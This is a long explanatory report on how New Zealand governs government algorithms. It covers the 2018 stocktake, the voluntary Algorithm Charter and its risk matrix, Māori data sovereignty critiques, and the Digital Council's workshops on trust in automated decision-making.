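# The Digital Council, the Algorithm Charter and the governance of government algorithms in New Zealand

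## The 2018 review of government algorithms and the offices responsible for them

Three pieces of work form the core of New Zealand's approach to government algorithms. In October 2018 officials published a review of the algorithms that 14 agencies were using. In July 2020 the government launched the voluntary Algorithm Charter. In 2021 the Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand, a group of outside advisers to ministers, published research on trust in automated decision-making.

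Stats NZ's *Algorithm assessment report* (2018), which sets out the review's results, defines a computer algorithm broadly, as any method or formula by which a computer works out an answer or completes a task. This covers both payroll calculations and statistical models of how likely a person is to reoffend. Officials focused mainly on operational algorithms, which are analytical processes that make, or materially inform, decisions with a significant effect on individuals or groups. They excluded models used only for research and policy, and asked only for examples of business rules, which are simple rules that leave little discretion, such as a formula for a benefit rate. Automated decision-making (ADM) is a broader term for any decision process in which computer algorithms carry out or inform some part, even if a person makes the final decision.

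### Who is responsible, and what they can compel

The State Services Commissioner, then the head of the public service, created the role of Government Chief Data Steward (GCDS) in 2017. The chief executive of Stats NZ, the national statistics office, holds the role and leads the use of data across government. On 4 September 2018, while the review was under way, a Cabinet committee authorised the GCDS to set mandatory standards for how agencies collect, manage and use data. New Zealand Cabinet's minute *Strengthening Data Leadership Across Government* (2018) records that the GCDS could also direct agencies to adopt common data tools, subject to an opt-out.

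*Strengthening Data Leadership Across Government to Enable More Effective Public Services*, the supporting Cabinet paper from the Office of the Minister of Statistics, sets out the limits of this mandate, which covered only public service departments and departmental agencies. It excluded the Police and Crown entities such as the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the state injury insurer. The Police and ACC both used algorithms on individual people. A group of chief executives would decide on exemptions, and each chief executive remained responsible for data use in their own agency. A power over the "use" of data appears wide enough for a binding standard on algorithms, but the first planned standards covered how agencies record names, street addresses and locations.

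The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) leads digital technology across government. In 2018 the chief executive of the Department of Internal Affairs held the post. The GCDO's functions moved to the Public Service Commission on 1 April 2026, according to the department's *Organisation Chart* (2026), and now sit in a new Government Digital Delivery Agency. The GCDO also leads decisions on digital investment and procurement for most agencies and Crown entities, under a change that the minister, Judith Collins, announced in Inside Government's *Chief officer to lead public service digital procurement*. However, Mitchell (2026), in *Sir Brian Roche says digital delivery system needs reset*, reported that an official review found the new agency had limited influence over funding, design and procurement. The GCDO's powers cover what agencies buy and build, but not when an algorithm may decide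 something about a person.

The Privacy Commissioner is an independent regulator of personal information. Under the Privacy Act 2020, the Commissioner can investigate complaints, issue compliance notices that require an agency to remedy a breach of the Act, and direct an agency to give people the information it holds about them. The Commissioner has the firmest legal powers of the three offices, but they are limited to matters the Act covers. Neither the 2020 Act as passed nor the 1993 Act it replaced has a rule specific to automated decisions.

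The general privacy principles still apply whenever an algorithm uses someone's personal information. *The use of algorithms in the New Zealand public sector*, a legal assessment from the University of Otago by Liddicoat, Gavaghan and colleagues, sets out what the principles require. An agency has to collect the information lawfully and for a clear purpose, check its accuracy before using it, and keep to that purpose unless an exception applies. The person can ask to see the information and to correct it, but the principles don't give them a right to a human decision-maker. The Official Information Act 1982 is the better route to an explanation, because it entitles people to the reasons for a department's decision about them. Liddicoat and colleagues thought it difficult to see why that right should not cover decisions made with algorithmic help, though no court had yet considered the question.

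John Edwards, the Privacy Commissioner at the time, called the legislation's silence on automated decisions a gap. In *Panel Presentation by the Privacy Commissioner, John Edwards*, Edwards (2018) recommended a new privacy principle that would limit the harms of automated decision-making and require "algorithmic transparency" in appropriate cases. He drew a comparison with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which had taken effect that May and gives people, with exceptions, a right not to be subject to automated decisions. Parliament passed the 2020 Act without such a principle.

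### The joint principles of May 2018

Guidance came sooner than law. After Stats NZ and the Commissioner's office had looked at how agencies used predictive risk modelling, the GCDS and the Commissioner issued six principles, Stats NZ and the Privacy Commissioner's *Principles for the safe and effective use of data and analytics* (2018). They ask agencies to:

- Deliver clear public benefit. This includes considering the views of everyone with a stake, checking policies for fairness and bias, and embedding te ao Māori (the Māori world view) through a partnership based on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 Treaty between Māori and the Crown.
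- Ensure data is fit for purpose. Decision-makers should know how accurate and complete the data is, and take special care when an agency first collected it for some other reason.
- Focus on people. Agencies should protect identities, bearing in mind that several anonymous datasets can identify a person once someone combines them.
- Maintain transparency. New Zealanders should know what data the government holds about them and who has access to it, and explanations of decisions should be in plain language.
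- Understand the limitations. Agencies should check regularly for bias and for over-reliance on correlations, and feed the results back into the design.
- Retain human oversight. Significant decisions should involve human judgement, and agencies should disclose automated decisions that affect people and offer a way to review them.

The principles carry no penalties. They also leave open how much human judgement is enough to count as oversight.

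### Why ministers ordered the review

On 7 May 2018 the ministers responsible for statistics, government digital services, justice and social development met to discuss topics including agencies' growing use of algorithms. A week later officials sent a briefing, *Review of Government Algorithms* (data.govt.nz, 2018), to James Shaw, the Minister of Statistics, and Clare Curran, the Minister for Government Digital Services. They warned that there was no central record of the tools or the decisions they supported. They proposed that the Government Chief Data Steward (GCDS) and the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) take stock of the tools and assess them against the six principles. Curran and Shaw announced the work on 23 May in *Government to undertake urgent algorithm stocktake* (2018).

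Seven weeks earlier, the public broadcaster RNZ had revealed that Immigration New Zealand was modelling data on overstayers. In RNZ's *Immigration NZ using data system to predict likely troublemakers*, a manager described an 18-month-old pilot that looked for demographic groups likely to cause harm or run up hospital debts. A day later, the agency confirmed that it had already used the pilot to deport "high priority" overstayers, according to RNZ's *Confirmation overstayers deported using profiling programme* (2018). The Immigration Minister, Iain Lees-Galloway, had not known about the pilot. Neither had the Privacy Commissioner's office, according to RNZ's *Privacy Commissioner wants details of immigration data analysis* (2018).

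Critics called the pilot racial profiling, which the minister denied. The tool was crude. StatsChat (2018), a statistics blog, looked at the released file and found a spreadsheet that added up points for a set of categories. RNZ (2018) reported in July, from documents obtained under the Official Information Act, that one pilot had targeted Indian students and that officials hoped to extend the "harm model" into a predictive one. Immigration New Zealand had scrapped the work by then.

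It is harder to establish whether the story prompted the review. Officials did not mention Immigration New Zealand in the released text of their briefing, though they withheld some passages. Curran and Shaw gave the growing interest in artificial intelligence as their reason. In *NZ to perform urgent algorithm 'stocktake' fearing data misuse within government*, McLean noted that the ministers had explained little and mentioned the immigration revelations alongside their announcement. In Stats NZ's later account, Vince and co-authors wrote only of "concern about data use".

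There is still fairly strong circumstantial evidence linking the immigration story to the review. The Minister of Justice, whose portfolio was represented on 7 May, had responded publicly to the revelations a month earlier, in RNZ's *Immigration programme goes beyond privacy law* (2018). Pundit's *Where did it algo wrong?* had used the episode to argue for a general stocktake of predictive tools in government. But the Privacy Commissioner's office was already researching predictive modelling across the public sector when the story broke, and ACC's use of a predictive tool had caused a smaller row in 2017. Most likely, the immigration story gave urgency to work for which there was already a case.

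### Design and findings

In June and July 2018 the 14 agencies answered a standard set of questions about which operational algorithms they used, who had built them, what safeguards applied and whether anyone had challenged a decision. The report summarises those answers and compares them in broad terms with the six principles. It contains no independent test of any tool. Liddicoat and colleagues count 32 algorithms in the report.

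The agencies reported that every algorithm served a policy with some public benefit, but nothing they supplied showed that they had considered the views of the people they would use the tools on. Three-quarters of the agencies described their operational algorithms on their websites, often in technical language or on pages that were hard to find. Only a minority had a formal process for considering an algorithm's limitations during development, and few reported regularly reviewing tools already in use. "There's plenty of scope to lift our game," Liz MacPherson, then the GCDS, said in Scoop's *Algorithms improve government policies and services*.

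Almost all the agencies wanted more central guidance and access to outside experts. The Department of Corrections, which ran one of the oldest tools in the review, saw no need for either.

### Three of the tools

That tool is ROC*ROI (Risk of Reconviction/Risk of Re-imprisonment). Corrections described it in data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Assessment* (2018), the published collection of the agencies' answers. The department's psychologists developed the method in 1995 with statisticians at the University of Canterbury. It uses around 30 variables from an offender's record, including age, sex, age at first offence, the number and seriousness of convictions, and time spent in prison. From these it calculates the probability, between 0 and 0.9999, that the person will be reconvicted and re-imprisoned for new offending within five years. A score below 0.3 counts as low risk and 0.7 or more as high.

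Case managers, probation officers and psychologists then weigh the score with other information when they decide how closely to supervise someone, which rehabilitation programmes to offer and what security classification a prisoner gets. They can override the score if they know something that is not in the record. The score also matters to the Parole Board, since prisoners labelled high-risk are expected to complete intensive rehabilitation.

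The tool does not use ethnicity as a variable, but this is a weaker safeguard than it may appear. Other variables can stand in for ethnicity, as Liddicoat and colleagues pointed out about algorithms in general, and criminal justice data often reflects historic or systemic racism, as Edwards had warned in his July talk. The Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, examined the tool in 2004. According to Corrections, the Tribunal's only adverse finding on the tool was that the department had failed to consult Māori when developing it.

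The Ministry of Social Development has used a different kind of model since 2012 to find school leavers at risk of long-term unemployment. Its inputs include where a young person lives, whether their parents received a benefit, school achievement and truancy, and any notification to Oranga Tamariki, the children's ministry. The model ranks school leavers and rates the top 10 percent as high risk, the next 10 percent as medium, the next 20 percent as low and the remaining 60 percent as very low. It refers everyone rated above "very low" to a service provider, which contacts them and offers help. The rating also determines how much funding the provider receives.

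Providers make their own assessment when they meet the young person and can ask the ministry to change the rating, which it does in most cases. More than 60,000 young people had accepted help by 2018, a third of them after a referral by the algorithm. Nobody has to accept, so a mistaken referral does little harm. A young person mistakenly rated "very low" may be harmed more, because they get no call, and the ministry described no check on such cases.

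Immigration New Zealand's visa tool sorts more than 800,000 applications a year. It compares the agency's information about an applicant with a set of risk rules. One "high risk" rule applies to anyone without an acceptable travel document. The tool then assigns a risk level, which guides how much checking an immigration officer does before granting or declining the visa. An internal committee, the Triage Reference Group, approves the rules.

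Experts write the rules, but many come from statistical modelling of past decisions, and most of those identify low-risk applicants. The agency insisted that the risk level "has no relationship with decision making", which is true only in a narrow sense. An officer who checks an application more thoroughly is more likely to find grounds for declining it, and rules based on past decisions can repeat the habits of the officers who made them. The agency was looking into automatic approval of low-risk applications.

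### How far people really decide

The report's main reassurance is that humans "review and decide on almost all significant decisions made by government agencies". The agencies' answers support this reasonably well as a description of procedure. The decisions they did automate were mostly approvals. The Department of Internal Affairs, for instance, renewed about 40 percent of passports automatically and passed the rest to staff.

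Stats NZ named two exceptions. Inland Revenue could automatically deduct money through a person's bank or employer to cover obligations such as child support, after giving the person a chance to settle. A bill then before Parliament would let an electronic system add fines to existing payment arrangements and order deductions. Legislation authorised the automation in the first case and would do so in the second, and in both the person could ask for a review afterwards.

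The answers are much weaker evidence about practice. They cover only 14 agencies, and each agency judged which of its own algorithms had a significant effect. Officials concluded that no agency had described a significant negative decision made automatically without human oversight. But in the answers on data.govt.nz, Immigration New Zealand described automated border checks that immediately message an airline to deny a passenger boarding or contact the agency. In the same submission, it described its overstayer pilot as a spreadsheet in "a testing phase", about three months after confirming to RNZ that it had used the pilot in deportations.

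The report gives no figures on how often staff depart from an algorithm's output, which would be the most direct evidence that their review is more than a formality. Liddicoat and colleagues cited research on automation in shipping, in which operators came to assume that a system was reliable and became worse at noticing its failures. They warned that a "human in the loop" could offer false reassurance.

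### What the review recommended

Officials mostly recommended that agencies or ministers give "consideration" to changes. Agencies could adopt formal policies on the balance between automated and human decisions, and find ways to hear from the people affected and to embed a te ao Māori perspective. They could build privacy, ethics and human rights into development and procurement, and review their algorithms regularly. Officials suggested that agencies give the public plain summaries and offer technical detail, possibly including the computer code, to those who wanted it. They also suggested a centre of excellence and a way for agencies to consult independent experts. A second phase could extend the review to Crown entities if the government found the resources.

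Liddicoat and colleagues observed that none of the recommendations called for new legal rights or protections. They saw growing agreement among commentators that individual rights need support from an oversight agency that can examine whether a system treats whole groups unfairly. The government instead chose a voluntary instrument, the Algorithm Charter. Shaw launched it in July 2020 and traced it to officials' 2018 conclusion that the safe use of operational algorithms required greater consistency across government.

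## How the Algorithm Charter was written and what it asks of agencies

Ministers chose a voluntary charter in June 2019, eight months after the review came out. Officials had offered them a compulsory action plan for agencies, a charter that agencies could choose to sign, and an effort to improve data ethics among government analysts. Officials recommended the last two. Some agencies thought a charter would do too little, while others objected that a compulsory plan would do too much. According to Stats NZ's *Responding to feedback on the Algorithm Charter* (2019), a briefing to James Shaw, ministers also agreed that the work could eventually lead to regulation of algorithms in both the public and private sectors.

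Officials modelled the Algorithm Charter on the Accessibility Charter, a voluntary pledge by agencies to make their information and services accessible to everyone. They copied its form, a short list of actions signed by a chief executive, but left out its reporting system. Agencies that sign the Accessibility Charter report on their progress every six months, and the reports go to the Minister for Disability Issues.

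Officials began softening the charter before the public saw it. The September 2019 draft covered an agency's algorithms generally and promised to "ensure" that agencies took account of communities such as Pasifika and disabled people. Stats NZ's *Algorithm Charter* (2019), the version released for consultation in October, covered only operational algorithms and similar techniques that inform significant decisions, and said agencies would consider those communities' perspectives "as appropriate".

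### Consultation and the redraft

The consultation ran from 17 October to 31 December 2019 and drew 34 submissions, 12 from individuals and 22 from organisations. Stats NZ's February briefing, *An Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020), summarises them. About two-thirds of submitters called a charter an important step, but 14 submitters said the government needed to do more to earn trust. Officials told Shaw there was "strong public support", which is a lot to conclude from 34 submissions, most of them from organisations with an interest in the subject.

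Officials then regrouped the draft's ten commitments under six headings and strengthened parts of the text. Agencies now had to engage actively with interested communities and consult the people an algorithm affects. They also had to provide a way to challenge a decision, whereas under the draft they only had to explain what methods existed. The commitment on te ao Māori now referred to the principles of the Treaty.

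Other promises shrank or disappeared between October 2019 and the final text:

- Agencies would have offered technical information about an algorithm and its data to anyone who asked. The final Charter has no such promise.
- Publishing how data is collected and stored was a firm commitment. It became one of several things that transparency "may include".
- An agency that withheld an explanation, for reasons such as national security, would have had to be clear about doing so. The final text only lets agencies hold back information when a "lawful restriction" applies.
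- Agencies would have built privacy, ethics and human rights into the development and procurement of algorithms. The Human Rights Commission supported this in its submission, but the final Charter relies on regular peer review instead.
- People would have been able to learn how to appeal "via a human". The final Charter promises a channel for appeals without saying that a person will hear them.

### The six commitments

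The final text, Stats NZ's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020), draws on the six joint principles of May 2018. The two documents' headings look similar, but their content differs in several places.

| Charter commitment | What an agency undertakes to do | Closest 2018 principle | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain clearly how algorithms inform decisions. This may include plain-English documentation and information about the data and processes | Maintain transparency | More attention to the algorithm itself, less to what data the government holds about people |
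| Partnership | Bring a te ao Māori perspective to the way it develops and uses algorithms, in line with Treaty principles | Deliver clear public benefit | One part of the principle becomes the whole commitment |
| People | Engage with people who have an interest in algorithms and consult those affected | Focus on people; deliver clear public benefit | Consultation takes the place of protecting identities |
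| Data | Understand the data's limitations; identify and manage bias | Ensure data is fit for purpose; understand the limitations | Two principles merge |
| Privacy, ethics and human rights | Have algorithms peer reviewed regularly for unintended consequences, and act on the results | No single equivalent | Peer review is new |
| Human oversight | Name a contact for public inquiries, provide a channel for challenges and appeals, and explain the role of humans | Retain human oversight | Adds a contact point but drops the expectation of human judgement |

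The most important change is to human oversight. The 2018 principles said that significant decisions should involve human judgement, whereas the Charter requires signatories to explain what role humans play, which an agency could truthfully do by stating that they play none. Submitters had asked for the Charter to keep human judgement in decision-making.

The Charter still lists the principles among the documents it "works together with". In the October draft, signatories would have promised to use them over the next five years.

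### The dispute over scope

Nine submitters wanted the Charter to cover more than operational algorithms, and three supported limiting it to them. Those who wanted a wider scope argued that all government algorithms should be fair and transparent, and that bias in policy and research models could carry over into later decisions. Those who supported the narrower scope thought it made the task manageable and covered the tools that most directly affected the public.

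Officials sided with the larger group. On 13 February 2020 they proposed that the Charter cover every new algorithm as soon as an agency signed, and every existing one after five years. The GCDS could then publish a quarterly list of the new algorithms. This would have given the public a partial register, which several submitters wanted.

Within two weeks, some agencies, including heavy users of data, told officials that the plan's wider scope was unworkable and that they would not sign on that basis. According to Stats NZ's *Feedback from agencies on the Algorithm Charter* (2020), they expected high compliance costs and delays to analytical work. They also argued that a longer list could reduce transparency, because the public would struggle to pick out the most important algorithms.

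The cost argument was plausible but hard to test. Based on the 2018 review, a Charter limited to operational algorithms would cover between one and six per agency, but officials had no confirmed figure for how many it would cover without that limit. Because the Charter was voluntary, the agencies could refuse to sign it even if they lost the argument, and it would have had little value without the heaviest users of data.

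Officials drew up four options for a ministers' meeting on 4 March:

1. Cover all algorithms, starting with new ones.
2. Do the same but leave out business rules.
3. Cover operational algorithms only.
4. Start with operational algorithms and extend the Charter after two years to everything except business rules.

Officials understood that the fourth option had broad support among agencies. The Covid-19 lockdown then delayed the work, and when they returned to Shaw in June they had a different answer.

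Stats NZ's *Releasing the Algorithm Charter* (2020), the briefing of 9 July, explains the compromise. The Charter would contain no technical definition of an algorithm. Instead, each agency would rate its own algorithms for risk, and the rating would determine whether the commitments applied. The case for dropping the definition is strong because, according to the Charter, a very simple algorithm can do as much harm as a complex one, depending on its use. Immigration New Zealand's overstayer spreadsheet is a good example.

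Under the compromise, no type of algorithm was automatically exempt, which met the public's main objection, but agencies could still decide for themselves to exclude most of their business rules. The dispute about which algorithms deserved scrutiny continued inside the agencies, where the public would find it harder to follow.

### The risk matrix

An agency rates an algorithm on two scales, the likelihood of an unintended adverse outcome and the impact of the decisions. Together, these give an overall risk rating. The columns below are separate scales, so an algorithm can be "probable" for likelihood and "low" for impact.

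| Likelihood | Impact | Overall rating and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable: unlikely but possible during standard operations | Low: isolated and/or not serious | Low: the agency *could* apply the Charter |
| Occasional: likely some time during standard operations | Moderate: reaches a moderate number of people and/or is moderately severe | Moderate: the agency *should* apply the Charter |
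| Probable: likely often during standard operations | High: widespread and/or serious | High: the agency *must* apply the Charter |

Bushell-Embling (2020) reported in *New Zealand agencies commit to algorithm charter* that agencies had agreed to apply the Charter to decisions that rank highly on both scales.

The other cases can require a lot of judgement. One example is ROC*ROI, the Department of Corrections' estimate of how likely an offender is to return to prison within five years. The score influences a prisoner's security classification and can affect the prospect of parole, so a mistake is serious, which points to a high impact. But the definitions overlap, since a serious mistake about one person is also "isolated", which fits the description of low impact. An agency has to decide whether severity matters more than the number of people affected, and severity is the more sensible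 choice for a tool that affects people's liberty.

Likelihood is harder to rate. Even if the scores are perfectly accurate, three in ten people who score exactly 0.7, the threshold for high risk, will not return to prison for new offending within the five years. If the adverse outcome is a high-risk label on someone who would have stayed out of prison, it happens often, so its likelihood is "probable". Combined with a high impact, that rating means Corrections must apply the Charter.

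Corrections could also count only the wrong final decisions, which staff make after weighing the score against other information. It might then choose "occasional", or "improbable" if it was very confident in its staff. The Charter does not specify which outcome to count. It also sets no timetable for repeating the rating, although the Department of Corrections' *Assessing risk of re-offending* notes that the tool's accuracy depends heavily on how relevant its original data still is.

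The text that officials sent Shaw on 9 July referred to the likelihood of "an adverse outcome", but the published version refers to "an unintended adverse outcome". This wording lets an agency leave intended adverse effects out of the likelihood rating. For example, closer supervision is bad for a person whom the tool correctly identifies as high risk, but Corrections intends it.

ROC*ROI still probably rates as high risk. The Charter's explanatory text says it is appropriate to apply the commitments wherever an algorithm can significantly affect people's wellbeing. But another agency could in good faith give a similar tool a lower rating, and it would not have to publish the rating or its reasons.

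Some agencies saw the problem before the launch and asked for detailed definitions. Officials replied that the Charter was a public commitment, not a technical document, and promised a guide with worked examples. They also warned Shaw that civil society groups might object to agencies judging their own risks, but defended the approach by saying that agencies had the public's interests at heart and knew their own work best. Expertise is a reasonable argument for involving agencies in the rating but a weaker one for leaving them to do it alone, since an agency that rates its algorithm as high risk gives itself more work. Stats NZ's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021) found that most agencies considered the matrix relatively simplistic.

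### The case for a regulator

The Charter has no legal force. It does not require agencies to report on their progress, and no one has the job of checking compliance or the power to penalise a breach. Its main safeguard was a promise to review the whole arrangement after 12 months.

Before ministers settled on a charter, researchers at the University of Otago had proposed stronger measures. In May 2019, Colin Gavaghan, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin, John Zerilli and Joy Liddicoat published *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand*, funded by the New Zealand Law Foundation. They called for regulation to guard against the dangers of government algorithms (New Zealand Law Society, *Regulation of government AI algorithms needed, says report*) and for regular checks of the algorithms' accuracy, with the results made public (University of Otago, 2019).

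Under the university's submission on the draft Charter, a new regulator would write best-practice guidelines and review agencies' own evaluations, asking for more information where necessary. It would also keep a register of government algorithms, report on them every year and monitor their effects. Ten submissions in all suggested a body or group to advise on the Charter or make its use more consistent. InternetNZ, the non-profit that runs the .nz domain, wanted the Charter to be compulsory for agencies with operational algorithms, and an agency with the resources to hear appeals against automated decisions.

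In their February briefing, officials answered that New Zealand's public service makes each chief executive responsible for their agency's decisions. People could already complain to the Ombudsman, who investigates government conduct, or to the Privacy Commissioner. The Charter would make good practice explicit without creating a new organisation. Officials added the contact point and the channel for appeals in response to the concerns about accountability.

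This answer addresses only part of the proposal. Complaints can help someone who knows that an algorithm influenced a decision and suspects a mistake, but they are much less useful for finding an error spread across thousands of decisions, where no single person sees the pattern. The regulator Otago proposed would have looked for such patterns without waiting for a complaint.

The Charter does recommend the Otago report for its discussion of how to define an algorithm, and lists it among its supporting documents. In Global Government Forum's *New Zealand launches government algorithm standards* (2020), Gavaghan found "plenty to like" in the Charter and thought other governments could use it as a blueprint. He added that everything would depend on implementation, and that an oversight body covering all of government still seemed a good idea. Shaw's planned review left open the possibility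 of such a body but did not commit the government to creating one.

Stats NZ sought submissions from regulators. The Human Rights Commission and the Office of the Auditor-General responded, but the Privacy Commissioner is not on the published list of submitters. The Charter did not give people the legal protection that John Edwards, then the Commissioner, had recommended in 2018.

### Te Mana Raraunga and Māori data sovereignty

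The most fundamental criticism came from Te Mana Raraunga, a network of more than 100 Māori researchers, practitioners and entrepreneurs. It advocates Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern data about Māori people, lands and resources. Its *Submission on the Review of the Draft Algorithm Charter* (2020) argued that a voluntary charter could not protect Māori rights and interests. It called for regulation that would hold agencies to account and provide redress, and for Māori governance of data at every level.

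The network objected that the officials who wrote the draft had assumed algorithms improve people's lives, without offering evidence that they do so for Māori. The officials had also relied heavily on transparency, but the network pointed out that an agency can explain exactly what it has done without showing that its actions were ethical or acceptable to the people affected. The network also found it unclear what embedding a te ao Māori perspective meant or how anyone would monitor it.

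In its submission, Te Mana Raraunga also questioned the draft's focus on individuals. Privacy rules protect a person's information, but an algorithm can stigmatise a whole iwi (tribe) or community without revealing anything about a particular member. Te Mana Raraunga therefore asked the government to recognise collective rights and to report regularly on how its algorithms affected Māori. It also wanted Māori to decide the rules for using Māori data.

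Officials accepted the criticism of the wording. They consulted Te Arawhiti, the office for Māori Crown relations, and added the reference to the principles of the Treaty. They declined to address data sovereignty in the Charter, saying the subject was complex and they were working on governance arrangements with the Data Iwi Leaders, who represent iwi on data matters. The final text says that Māori data sovereignty requires "separate consideration". It does not require agencies to report on effects on Māori.

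The reply does not address the main disagreement. An agency can bring a Māori perspective into its work and still make every decision itself. Te Mana Raraunga was asking for authority over some of those decisions, and clearer wording could not give it that.

### The launch and the "world first"

Shaw launched the Charter in late July 2020 with 21 signatories. They included Corrections, Inland Revenue, Oranga Tamariki, the Ministry of Social Development and the injury insurer ACC, all of which made or informed decisions about individuals. One advantage of a voluntary document was that it could include Crown entities such as ACC, which the GCDS's power to set mandatory standards did not cover.

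The list of signatories also had important gaps. The Police and the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, which runs Immigration New Zealand, had not signed, though both joined later. The intelligence agencies also stayed out. Their heads had told officials that the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security already oversaw their algorithms rigorously enough. A spokesman for Shaw's office said at the time that no agency had ruled out signing.

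In *New Algorithm Charter a world-first*, Shaw said the government was the first in the world to set standards for public agencies' use of algorithms. Taken literally, this was wrong, because Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making had taken effect in April 2019 and bound most federal departments. France had gone further and put algorithmic transparency into legislation, according to *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms*, a commentary by the law firm Buddle Findlay.

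The claim that the Charter was a world first is easier to defend in a narrower form. *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*, a later critique of New Zealand's AI policy, compares the Charter with the Canadian directive and still calls "world first" a fair description. The Charter explicitly asked agencies to engage with affected communities and embed an Indigenous perspective, whereas Canada required community engagement only where an impact assessment showed a need for it and did not require an Indigenous perspective.

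Canada's rules gave much more practical detail than New Zealand's. Both governments wanted agencies to explain decisions and use peer review, but only Canada specified what a sufficient explanation contains, which levels of impact required peer review and who was qualified to carry it out. Canada also matched human involvement to the level of impact, so a low-impact system could run without a person involved in each decision. Canadian departments had to publish their impact assessments on a government website, while New Zealand agencies did not have to publish their risk ratings.

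## The Digital Council's research and its judgement of the Charter

The Digital Council was a group of seven outside advisers to ministers. It could recommend changes to the Charter but had no power over government agencies. James Shaw and Kris Faafoi, then the Minister for Government Digital Services, announced its members in early 2020 in Scoop's *Digital Experts To Provide Advice On Technological Change*. They asked the Council to advise on how new technologies and uses of data could improve people's lives.

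The Digital Council grew out of the government's failed attempt to appoint a chief technology officer. The government had recruited Derek Handley, but withdrew the role and paid compensation after an undisclosed meeting about the job between him and Clare Curran, the minister who had announced the algorithm stocktake, became public. Curran also lost her place in Cabinet. Wright (2020), in *New Digital Council takes on abandoned CTO role*, reported that Curran's successor, Megan Woods, thought it would be hard to find one person with all the necessary skills. The government set up a small advisory group instead, and the Digital Council replaced it after the group finished its work in late 2019.

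Mitchell Pham, chair of the industry body NZTech, also chaired the Council. Its members included Marianne Elliott, a researcher and consultant, and Colin Gavaghan, a law professor who had co-written the University of Otago's call for regulation of government algorithms. Elliott and Gavaghan led the Council's 2020 research project on trust in automated decision-making (ADM). The Council had chosen the topic by early June, according to a Stats NZ briefing, *Aide memoire to the Minister of Statistics* (2020), but its workshops took place after the Charter's launch in July.

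### How the study worked

Toi Āria, a design research unit at Massey University, ran the workshops in September and October 2020 in Christchurch, Wellington and Palmerston North, and online. The Digital Council for Aotearoa New Zealand's *Towards trustworthy and trusted automated decision-making in Aotearoa* (2020) reports 186 participants in its text and 187 in its demographic tables.

The Council wanted to hear from people who are often affected by algorithms but rarely have a say in their design. Community organisations helped it recruit blind and vision-impaired people, women with migrant and refugee backgrounds, young people who had been in care, Māori and Pacific youth, and members of other ethnic communities. Whānau Ora navigators, who are Māori health advocates, and members of the general public also took part.

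Participants discussed fictional scenarios that the researchers had adapted from real uses of algorithms. There were six, each in two parts:

| Scenario | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Media | A streaming service recommends films and music | The service asks for more information to refine its recommendations |
| Recruitment | A search engine sorts job listings and collects personal data | An algorithm filters the participant's CV |
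| Youth support | The Ministry of Social Development offers help to the participant's teenager because of a risk score | How accurate the score is and whether the help works |
| Immigration | A risk tool speeds up visa decisions | What happens on appeal |
| Health | An algorithm sets priorities on a hospital waiting list | The hospital board adjusts priorities to make them fairer to Māori and Pacific patients |
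| Criminal justice | ROC*ROI, the reoffending tool, informs decisions such as parole | Whether the tool is statistically and socially fair |

Participants showed their reactions on a Comfort Board, a large floor mat with two scales from 1 to 7. One scale measured trust in the use of the algorithm and the other its perceived benefit, so participants could record a large benefit but little trust. Facilitators then asked what would make people more comfortable, and each workshop grouped the answers into themes and set priorities. Online groups used a shared digital whiteboard.

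The Council does not appear to have published the scores. They are not in its report or in *Towards trustworthy and trusted automated decision-making in Aotearoa*, the account by the design unit Toi Āria. The supporting documents the Council listed are the literature reviews and the full scenarios. Without the scores, readers cannot tell how much more comfortable people were with film recommendations than with a parole tool, or how much they disagreed with one another. The findings rely instead on quotations and words such as "many" and "generally".

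The Council acknowledged that its sample was not statistically representative, partly because of Covid-19 restrictions and limited resources. It held no workshops specifically for people in Auckland, rural areas or the wider disabled community, though it consulted the Disabled People's Organisations Coalition separately. Only 18 participants said they lived in a rural area, compared with 153 in urban areas. Fifty-three participants were aged 18 to 24.

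A sample of this kind can reveal problems that officials have missed, but not how common an opinion is. IT Brief's headline *New Zealanders uneasy over automated decision-making* (2021) is therefore a broader claim than the evidence supports.

The researchers also used a review of the literature on trust and ADM by Brainbox, a research institute. Te Kotahi Research Institute reviewed Māori perspectives and held a wānanga, a meeting for discussion and learning, with Māori technology experts on 21 October. The research team interviewed officials from Britain, Canada and Singapore. In December the Data Ethics Advisory Group, which the Government Chief Data Steward (GCDS) had convened in 2019, reviewed a draft. The group took no minutes, according to Stats NZ's *Official Information Act request* (2022), so there is no official record of its views.

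### What participants said

Participants were fairly comfortable with algorithms that did simple, low-risk tasks quickly or assisted a human. "An algorithm is good for things like buying petrol," said someone in the Māori and Pacific youth workshop. They were generally less comfortable when an algorithm informed a complex decision with major effects on someone's life. For those decisions they wanted empathy, discretion and an understanding of culture, or, as one member of the public put it, "a human in the mix".

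People did not always prefer a human when the stakes were high. A participant in the Pacific youth leaders' workshop would have trusted an algorithm with real-time data over a doctor, because doctors get tired and emotional. An algorithm that worked as designed could still make people uncomfortable if they thought the resulting help was poor. A young person with care experience said the issue with the youth support tool was "what they're doing afterwards", not what it tested.

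Many participants distrusted the agencies themselves, especially in the workshops with Māori, Pacific and blind or vision-impaired people. *Towards trusted and trustworthy automated decision making in Aotearoa*, a talk by two members of the research team (Brown and Pendergrast, 2024), quotes a participant who trusted a computer to follow a checklist but added, "It's the decisions that I'm dubious about". Another participant warned that government data about communities that distrust the Crown would "contain lies", because people do not tell officials the truth. If so, distrust makes the data less accurate, and an agency that tests its algorithm against the same data may not discover the problem.

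Participants also worried that algorithms would repeat past discrimination. In the criminal justice scenario, one pointed out that reoffending data covers only people the police catch and the courts convict, so any bias in policing or the courts carries over into the risk scores. Others objected that agencies collect data when people are in trouble and stop when their lives improve. A Whānau Ora navigator asked agencies to "focus on what matters to us, not what's the matter with us".

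Some participants were surprised that government agencies used algorithms at all. They wanted four kinds of transparency:

- **The wider system:** its purpose, who built it, who oversees it, what effects it has and how often it makes mistakes.
- **Data use:** which data the agency uses, how it collected the data and how long it keeps it.
- **Criteria:** the rules and weightings behind decisions, and the reasons for a particular decision. Participants recognised that too much detail could help people game the system.
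- **The algorithm itself:** the code and how it produces a result, in terms that people can understand.

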